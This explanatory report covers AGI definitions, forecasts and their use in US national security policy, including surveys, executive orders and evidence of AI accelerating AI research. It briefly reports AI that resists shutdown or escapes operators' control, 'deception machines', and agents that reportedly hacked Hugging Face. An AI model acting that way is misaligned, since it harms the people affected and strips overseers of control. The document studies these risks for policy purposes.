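# AGI Timelines and Their Use in US National Security Policy

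## What is AGI, and why do US security officials care when it arrives?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as writing software, designing an experiment or planning a campaign. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. US officials, legislators and defence analysts now use these forecasts when they argue over who may buy advanced computer chips, how much public money should go into AI research and what the armed forces should prepare for. They disagree about when AGI will arrive, and often about what it would be.

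### The basic terms

*Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), by Oliver Stephenson, a policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, sorts AI into three classes. Narrow AI does one job, such as recognising images, and is already widely used. AGI would do the large majority of economically valuable mental work at least as well as a skilled person, and could learn and move between fields, including AI research. Superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, including science and strategy. Stephenson acknowledges that experts share no single definition of AGI, and US laws and officials use several.

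The vocabulary became more confusing on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever it had written "artificial intelligence". The order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI, which can cover even a spam filter. In official papers, "Super Intelligence" therefore means AI of any kind, while the single word "superintelligence" keeps its older and much stronger meaning.

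The most likely forerunners of AGI are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of private companies build. Building one requires compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at full capacity. Models have improved predictably as developers trained them on more data with more compute. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws, and people who expect AGI soon rely heavily on them. Governments can also restrict access to compute, since chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop.

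An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI does the next round faster. Security planners care about this loop because it could turn one country's lead of a few months over another into a much larger gap in capability. If two laboratories are six months apart and AI makes the leader's research five times faster, the leader will make what would have been two and a half years of progress at the old pace by the time its rival reaches the leader's current position. This assumes that the leader has enough compute to run the extra experiments and that nobody steals the model. Stephenson also reports an opposing view, which treats AI as a "normal technology" like steam power or electricity. Its supporters expect diminishing returns from scaling and slow absorption into the economy, so they think a six-month lead gives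 the leader at most six months of extra progress.

### Why a timeline is a spread of years

A careful forecast gives probabilities over many years. Suppose that two forecasters, both invented for the purpose, answer in late 2026 the question of when AGI will exist:

| | 10% chance by the end of | 50% chance by the end of (median) | 90% chance by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2029 | 2035 | 2065 |
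| Forecaster B | 2033 | 2035 | 2038 |

A and B might both say "2035" if a senator asked for a year. But A gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2029, 40% that it arrives between 2030 and 2035, 40% between 2036 and 2065, and 10% that it arrives later or never. If A is right, a defence programme that finishes at the end of 2029 has a 10% chance of coming too late. B would put that risk lower, probably close to zero. A also gives a 10% chance that AGI still won't have arrived by the end of 2065, when anything built in 2029 will have been scrapped.

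A speech that gives only one year leaves all of this out, and that year may not even be a median. Some speakers mean the single most likely year, which in a lopsided spread like A's is usually earlier than the median. Others mean the earliest year worth preparing for. The year also depends on how AGI is defined, since the same person will give a later year for a system that does every cognitive task than for one that does most of them.

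In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, brought about 80 people from government, industry and research to the US Capitol to discuss AGI. According to the Federation, several participants called past forecasts unreliable and warned against basing policy on any one estimate. Several also pointed out that expert timelines had kept getting shorter. Estimates now range from within the decade to late this century or beyond.

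### What security planners expect from AGI

Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, put a question to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. What would the government do if, in the next few years, a leading laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones? Mitre is a former Pentagon official who directs work on global risks at RAND, a non-profit research organisation that advises government. He named five problems that AGI could bring:

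- A sudden "wonder weapon" could give its first owner a decisive advantage. His example is a cyber capability so good at finding holes in an enemy's defences that one strike disables the enemy's means of striking back.
- The balance of power could shift as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. It might favour those who hide over those who search, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
- Non-experts could get step-by-step help with dangerous weapons, such as virulent malware.
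- An AGI could act on its own in ways its makers did not intend, and in the extreme resist being switched off.
- The pursuit of AGI could itself make the world less stable, as rival states arm or strike early out of fear.

The date matters differently for each of these problems. With a wonder weapon, the main issue is who gets it first and by how many months. On the wider shift in power, Mitre drew on the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. If that pattern holds, a long contest will follow the first AGI, and the inventor may still lose it. The instability problem can arise even if AGI never does. Mitre told the senators that nations' beliefs about AGI's feasibility could matter as much as the technology. A government that expects its rival to have AGI in two years may act on that expectation, so a wrong forecast can do as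 much damage as a right one.

AGI matters economically for the same reason it matters militarily. One speaker at the Capitol forum described it as general cognitive labour that can be scaled up, with compute as the only limit on how many "workers" a country can run. Participants thought early adopters might build up advantages in research and decision-making, though they also noted China's emphasis on spreading "good enough" AI through its industries.

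These arguments are all based on scenarios. Mitre argued to the senators that AGI was plausible and that its consequences would be grave, but he did not give a probability that it would arrive by any particular year. His argument is a fair reason to make plans, but it is not enough on its own to determine how much money or diplomatic goodwill to commit to them.

### The time that governments need

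Governments move slowly, so AGI is a problem for them now even though its arrival date is uncertain. In a video published with his testimony, Mitre listed work that has to be done before AGI arrives. Officials must understand a technology that private companies, not the government, are developing. The armed forces must find uses for it, which takes computing capacity, suitable networks and operators who have had time to experiment. Someone must also plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

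None of that requires a forecast. RAND researchers declined to guess whether AGI would come in a few years, a few decades or never, and still urged the government to start preparing. Participants at the Capitol forum took much the same position when they discussed "no-regrets" measures that would be worth taking whichever forecast proved right: war games, independent testing of models, and better exchange of information with the companies. The argument for inexpensive preparation is hard to fault, even though the forum's evidence has limits. The Future of Life Institute paid for the event and the report, and the forum's anonymity rule makes it impossible to tell which views came from serving officials.

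AGI's arrival date starts to matter when a measure is very expensive or rules out another. Mitre told RAND's interviewer that a crash national programme makes sense for someone who cares above all about keeping the US lead, but might spur China to race. A moratorium would allow more time to make AI controllable, but might let China or another country pull ahead. A planner who expects AGI in 2029 and one who expects it in 2065 can agree on war games, but they will find it much harder to agree on a crash programme or a moratorium.

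### Who decides what

The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, within existing law and without waiting for Congress. In a January 2025 order (reproduced by CustomsMobile), Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his science adviser, his special adviser on AI and his national security adviser 180 days to produce an action plan with other officials. In a crisis over AGI, the cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee would meet to decide what to recommend to him. RAND simulates such meetings in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI".

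The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is the main agency responsible for chips. BIS runs most export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go abroad and to whom, and it can change many of them without new legislation. The Commerce Department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

The Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces and plans for wars in which both sides have it. The intelligence agencies assess rivals' progress in AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, also helps protect US systems from foreign spies.

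Congress directs both through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy; separate spending laws supply the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows how detailed its instructions can be. Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, subject to waivers, and told the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. It ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to shape its strategy for advanced AI. It also limited the funds for a command-and-control project until the secretary of defense supplies a framework for guiding the investment.

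Advisers have no such powers. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) reports to Congress and cannot make policy, though its 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI drew wide attention. RAND publishes research and sends witnesses to hearings. An AGI date from either body is advice and binds nobody until an official or a legislator writes it, or a measure based on it, into a rule, an order or a law.

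### How AGI entered the security debate

Mitre and Predd recall in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that a decade ago few people expected AGI in their lifetimes. Washington was worried about AI in general before it was worried about AGI. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defence bill, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its chair. The commissioners unanimously approved their final report, which they submitted on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). They wanted the United States to win a technology competition with China, which they described as an AI peer in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2021).

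The commission's strategy was to make the country "AI-ready by 2025", according to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*. That year was a deadline for the government's own preparations, not a forecast of AGI. It came seven years after the statute that set up the commission, which gives an idea of how quickly officials planned to move.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators who had never read a technical paper could try a general-purpose model. OpenAI had long named AGI as its goal, which now seemed less far-fetched. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for the Aspen Strategy Group, whose readers work on foreign policy. The paper argued that if existing trends continued, AI would probably reach human level across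 a broad range of cognitive tasks. The USCC made its proposal in 2024, and Mitre testified to the Senate in March 2025.

Official policy has moved quickly since then, and it is mostly framed in terms of leadership and competition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the July 2025 AI Action Plan among the president's achievements and presents it as a way to remove regulation that holds the industry back. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives security more attention. In it, Trump said that advanced AI raises new national security considerations and requires coordinated action across agencies.

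That coordination now falls largely to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said (Cybernews, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*). The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. Its reported charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

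## What do US laws and officials mean by "AGI"?

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which creates the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, uses the term "artificial general intelligence" four times but doesn't define it. The section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025).

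Five earlier documents might supply the missing definition of AGI. The National Security Commission on AI summarised its 2021 findings in its *Final Report Executive Summary*. President Biden defined his terms in the 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The USCC defined AGI in its 2024 annual report, which called for a Manhattan Project-style programme. Trump's advisers wrote the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Senate received S.2604, a bill about AGI in the Pentagon, the same year. Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker, summarises the bill.

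| Text | Main term | Meaning | Could anyone test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, final report (2021) | "AI" | Computers' ability to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, in some cases better than people | Yes, but many ordinary programs pass |
| National Security Memorandum (October 2024) | "Frontier AI model" | A general-purpose system near the best performance on public benchmarks or similar assessments | Yes, by ranking models against each other |
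| USCC annual report (2024) | "AGI" | At least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and better than the sharpest minds at every task | One failure rules a system out, but no set of tests could cover every task |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | "Frontier" AI | None | No |
| S.2604 (2025) | "AGI" | AI that potentially matches or exceeds human intelligence across most cognitive tasks (Congress Docket's wording) | Only after someone lists the tasks and decides how to count them |
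| Section 1535 (December 2025) | "Advanced" AI, including "AGI" | None for either term | No |

### From "AI" to "AGI" and halfway back

The 2021 commissioners were describing AI as a whole, which they called a "field of fields". Even a system that can do only one task meets their description if that task would otherwise need human intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played chess better than any person but could do nothing else.

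Biden's memorandum contains the only definition of the six that an official could readily apply to a new model. It defines a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by public benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. Biden did not specify how near a model must be, but an official can at least rank the models and choose a cutoff. Because the measure is relative, a model leaves the frontier when newer ones overtake it, and there would still be frontier models if progress stopped well short of human level. The term therefore implies no forecast of AI progress. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden wrote that it was impossible to predict with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating" and that AI might become still more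 general-purpose.

The USCC's definition is the most demanding. It combines two different thresholds, equality with people in every cognitive domain and superiority to the best human minds at every task. In Stephenson's terms, a system that met only the first would be AGI, and one that met the second would be close to superintelligence. If Congress had funded the commission's programme and it had produced human-level AI, it would still have been unclear whether the programme was finished.

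The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, does not name AGI as the goal of the race. It discusses the security risks of "frontier" AI systems but does not define "frontier".

S.2604 would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. According to Congress Docket's summary of the bill's definition, a system would have to match people at only *most* cognitive tasks, a far easier test than the USCC's, which requires *every* task. The summary also includes the word "potentially", which, read literally, would allow a system that has not yet matched anyone to qualify. If the bill uses the same wording, a developer could argue for or against calling almost any leading model AGI.

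Section 1535 looks like a rewrite of that bill. Both have the same two co-chairs, the same deadline of 1 April 2026 for setting up the committee, the same date for its report and the same expiry at the end of 2027. The version that became law dropped "General" from the committee's name, made AGI one topic among several and removed the definition of AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* therefore used a definition from IBM, under which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task", a much stricter standard than the Senate bill's "most".

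Leaving the definition of AGI open lets the committee start work without a long argument over words. But two members could disagree about whether China is pursuing AGI and both be right by their own definitions.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

Trump's September order on "Super Intelligence", Executive Order 14434, applies to agencies' letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It also says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", according to the text in Hindustan Times. Agencies do not have to change earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants.

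Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that "SI" borrows, for now, a statutory definition covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition does not require human-level ability.

Trump's stated reason in the order is that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists coined the name "artificial intelligence". A week earlier, he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). Hindustan Times reports that another aim is to improve the technology's poor public image, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. The order doesn't mention public opinion.

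The order has little legal force outside the government. Law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that it changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. Trump's remarks have gone further. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He later announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would make the new term mandatory. The commission could press companies through guidance and reviews of their filings, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

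Only Congress can change the statutory definition. Trump's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new one that reflects the powers of frontier systems. The order does not require the White House to publish the proposal. If Congress limited the definition to the most capable models and applied it throughout existing law, statutes that now cover all AI could stop covering ordinary systems.

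The more immediate problem is that the term already had another meaning. Trump chose what the standfirst to *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls "an existing term of art". The official term differs from the older one only by a space and two capital letters, which a listener can't hear. When Kratsios told the UN Security Council that sovereign nations would "adopt superintelligence", MeriTalk printed it as one word. Someone who knew only the older meaning would think he was urging governments to adopt machines far more intelligent than people. He was almost certainly talking about AI in general, since he also spoke of using existing laws against harmful uses of it.

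The renaming matters to anyone who collects official forecasts. An official who promises "SI by 2028" is not predicting anything new, because SI in the official sense already exists. Lawyers also warn in the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* that a federal document that never mentions "artificial intelligence" may still be about AI, under the new name. Trump's order does not mention AGI. It replaces only the phrases "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", so on a literal reading Pentagon officials may go on writing "artificial general intelligence".

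### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of general reasoning, published Astra's scores the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

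OpenAI declared the test saturated. The Spanish newspaper Expansión published an article headlined *AGI has arrived* (2026). The article also reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such claims, disputed that Astra was AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Astra is a frontier AI model under Biden's definition. It also counts as "Super Intelligence" under Trump's order, along with a lot of software that nobody would call AGI.

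Astra fails the USCC's definition because, on the comparable score, people can do something that it can't do reliably, and one such task is enough. A supporter could cite the 99.9% and say that the right harness removes this example, but others would remain. Also in September, OpenAI reported that people had to step in during more than half of its agents' successful research tasks lasting four to eight hours (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). Its researchers would hardly need to step in so often if OpenAI had a system that beat the best minds at every task.

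The summary of the Senate bill doesn't indicate whether "most cognitive tasks" means most tasks by number or by the working hours they take up. In an invented example, Astra matches skilled people at 60 of 100 tasks that officials have listed, but those 60 take up only 30% of people's working hours. Astra would then be AGI by number of tasks but fall well short by hours.

Section 1535 doesn't settle the matter either, though Astra may still fall within the committee's remit. Congress told the committee to make policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" when the law passed or at present, depending on how "existing" is read. If it means existing in December 2025, when the law passed, Astra very probably qualifies. If it means existing today, Astra stopped qualifying when OpenAI built it, and every later model will stop qualifying when it is built.

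None of the six texts creates a power or duty that begins when someone builds AGI, so the dispute over whether Astra qualifies has no direct legal effect. The choice of definition does greatly affect forecasts, because someone who accepts Astra as AGI would say AGI arrived in September 2026, while someone who uses the USCC's definition could look at the same results and still expect it to be many years away.

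### Whether to drop the term

Some specialists would rather name the abilities that worry them than talk about AGI. At the 2025 forum in the US Capitol, some speakers used the term to mean something other than scalable cognitive labour. One called sufficiently advanced systems "deception machines" that would keep governments and armed forces in a permanent fog of war, and another meant AI that could greatly speed up AI research. These abilities could arrive years apart, because a system that can deceive governments need not be good at AI research. Participants therefore wanted thresholds that officials could use, such as the ability to automate a large share of research or to work alone for long periods, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI has AGI in its mission statement, has called AGI "not a super useful term".

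The government has already tried this approach. In the 2024 memorandum Biden told the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to seek early tests of at least two frontier models. The testers were to find out whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious acts on its own;
- automate the building of other models with those abilities.

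A tester can answer each of these, at least partially. For example, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability in *Path to Astra* (2026), the highest level in its safety framework, and restricted access to its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI could do both without first deciding whether Astra was AGI.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) criticizes the term more harshly, arguing that its vagueness is useful to AGI's promoters because investors and governments can't check a promise with no clear content or fixed date. A narrowly defined product such as insulin either works or visibly fails, but promoters of a vague one can change what they are promising. The paper is theoretical and draws on public statements by AGI's backers, so it can't show how much money or attention the vagueness has brought in. Its argument also doesn't imply that highly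 general AI is far away. The comparison with insulin still fits Section 1535 rather well, because without a definition of AGI, nobody could show that it was late.

The best argument against relying on a list of dangers is that it covers only those its drafters thought of and divides them among agencies. Biden assigned testing for cyber threats to the NSA and for nuclear threats to the Energy Department. Neither agency was assigned to consider what happens when one system poses both threats and can also do the work of analysts, programmers and staff officers across the government. Biden recognised the difficulty in the same memorandum, where he wrote that AI's use "cannot be relegated to a single institutional silo". Someone has to plan for systems with such general abilities, and needs a term for that generality to do so.

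This is a good reason to keep "AGI" as the name of a scenario in a war game or a long-range study, but not to put the word in a rule or a forecast, where officials must be able to tell whether AGI has happened. Congress wants the Pentagon's committee to deliver its findings by 31 January 2027, including an analysis of the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee's members will have to agree on what AGI is before they can put a date on it.

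## When do security officials and researchers expect AGI?

In mid-2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners and other experts when they expected AGI. Their median answer was 2032 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). The medians of researchers' forecasts from the same year range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the researchers were forecasting different things. In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, after outside investigators concluded that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading US AI developer.

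### The practitioners' survey

IST's respondents answered about 70 questions each between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Mauro quotes IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, as saying that they included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors on the National Security Council staff. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Pentagon and 21% in the intelligence agencies. Only 9% had worked in the Commerce Department, which runs most chip export controls.

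IST's staff sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered $150 for a completed survey. The sample isn't representative of the security community, and IST acknowledges that it probably includes too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. A larger sample recruited in the same way would be just as skewed, although Reiner and a retired general claim in the foreword that the sample size kept the group from leaning too far either way. The Future of Life Institute, which also paid for the 2025 forum at the Capitol, supported the survey.

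The paper defines an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and an "ASI-like" system as one that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. Neither definition includes a test, and "human-level" could mean the level of an ordinary person or of a specialist.

Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AGI. The headline date of 2032 is the median of the 50% years. Some 63% of respondents put their 50% year at 2032 or earlier, and 80% put it at 2035 or earlier. The second figure is the share of respondents who saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, not the probability of AGI by then.

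The median year respondents gave for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038. The median gap between a respondent's dates for AGI and superintelligence was five years, and 81% expected the step within ten years of AGI. Twenty respondents said it would never happen.

Seventeen people, about 15% of the sample, gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90% year earlier than their 50% year. The survey kept only the middle year from these responses. The median is therefore more reliable than the survey's estimates of the spread, although planners most need the early end of that spread.

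Respondents disagreed more in their written comments than in the dates they gave. One complained that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI". A vocal minority rejected the exercise, and one of them wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." Others suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment.

All the respondents were based in the United States, and 16 of them answered in an interview, where people may give more socially acceptable answers than they would in private. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the first ones. The survey's timing matters more for the forecast dates. The survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also came months before the November report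 on Anthropic's research. Several respondents said their forecasts had already moved earlier in recent months, so repeating the survey today might well produce an earlier median.

### How much risk the practitioners would accept

Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. Many said the government has no threshold or procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision.

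Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. At the survey's launch, its lead author said that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. That is inconsistent with the survey's results, because the median respondent thought it less likely than not.

Respondents gave much lower probabilities for catastrophe. For an AI-caused disaster that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% gave a probability of 10% or more, and the most common answers were between 1% and 5%. A majority put the risk of human extinction below 1%. Respondents evidently don't equate loss of control with disaster. Some may have been thinking of a single system temporarily escaping its operators, which is roughly what happened in the Hugging Face hack.

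IST also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% said less than 1%, 26% said 5% or more (including 12% who would accept 20% or more), and 24% were too unsure to name a figure. In the most quoted result, 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept. That percentage covers only the 56 people who gave figures for both the risk and their limit, so it amounts to about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample. Of the 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% put it in the same range. The finding is still troubling, but it doesn't show that most practitioners think the risk is already too high.

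### Foreign policy experts on 2035

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reports what foreign policy experts expect the world to look like by 2035. It gives no date for AGI, but it shows that the experts disagree about how many actors will be able to build frontier AI, a question on which many AGI forecasts depend. About 46% expect only a few actors to have that ability in 2035, while 54% expect dozens of states and other groups to have it.

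The Council's staff suggest that the first group expects scaling laws to hold, which would keep the best models very expensive, while the second expects better algorithms or chips to make frontier models small and cheap. Either could be compatible with AGI by 2035, but a long US lead is much easier to imagine in the first case. Two officials who agree on the date may therefore still disagree about what it means for their country.

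The experts agreed far more about government. Only 5% expect domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI, and more than 70% think a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change.

### What named officials have said

Officials speaking under their own names are usually vaguer than anonymous survey respondents. Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, gave one of the clearer forecasts on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in March 2025. He expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would apply to these systems.

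Trump's advisers took the opposite view later that year, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a large step towards AGI. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene version of an article by Lovely for MIT Technology Review, reports that David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said the predictions of the "doomers" had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had now effectively disproved, but he did not offer a later date.

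Trump and Vice President JD Vance have since talked a good deal about the AI race but have said very little about when it will end. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI wins," and dismissed warnings about things he said would never happen. Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. Neither gave a date in the remarks collected in *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to Trump.

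A third group, which includes RAND's Jim Mitre, the keynote speaker at the IST launch, declines to name a year. RAND's later strategy for an "uncertain path to superintelligence" does not give one either. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND advises the government to spend money now on keeping its options open, because too much about the next phase is unknown.

The most alarming forecast from anyone close to the government comes from Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, a Japanese account of an interview published on 16 November, reports that he put the chance of superintelligence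 within a year at about one in three if development continues at its present pace. He was speaking for himself, not for the government.

### Why forecasts shortened in November 2026

METR's "time horizon" has been the most widely used evidence on timelines for several years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and reported only that the model's horizon was "at least 16 hours", because METR's current tasks do not reliably measure anything longer.

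If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, it would reach a working month of 167 hours after about 3.4 doublings, in spring 2027. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take until early 2028. Predicting AGI is harder than extending this trend, because a model that reaches a one-month horizon would still fail half of its month-long software tasks, and it may be much worse at running a negotiation or judging which research question is worth a month of work.

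The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to bridge that gap with a model. According to its August 2026 update, the group uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) developers need to automate coding fully. It then estimates how much that automation would speed up AI research, and therefore when the later milestones would follow.

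METR has now tried to measure that feedback directly. Its investigators spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal work for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

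METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, with a total speedup of 1.9 times, AI alone would be speeding up Anthropic's progress by about 1.7 times. All of the group's forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. Eli Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027. According to thezvi's newsletter *Quickly, There's No Time*, the group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

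Whether the acceleration will compound matters more than its present size. If progress stays at twice the old pace for a year, that year yields two years' worth of progress. If the pace instead doubles every three months, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16 times the old pace, the year yields seven and a half years' worth. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the acceleration will compound and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not work on its report.

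There are good reasons to be more cautious than that. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the central judgement. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index measures tasks that are easy to score, which may be the ones where AI improves fastest. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while measured progress had not quite doubled. Either they overestimate the help, or something other than their working speed is limiting research. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

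Even people who expected AI progress to accelerate disagree about when AGI will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, thinks progress is very fast and wants it slowed, yet he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He warns against plans that work only if the decisive events happen in 2027 and against plans that assume they won't.

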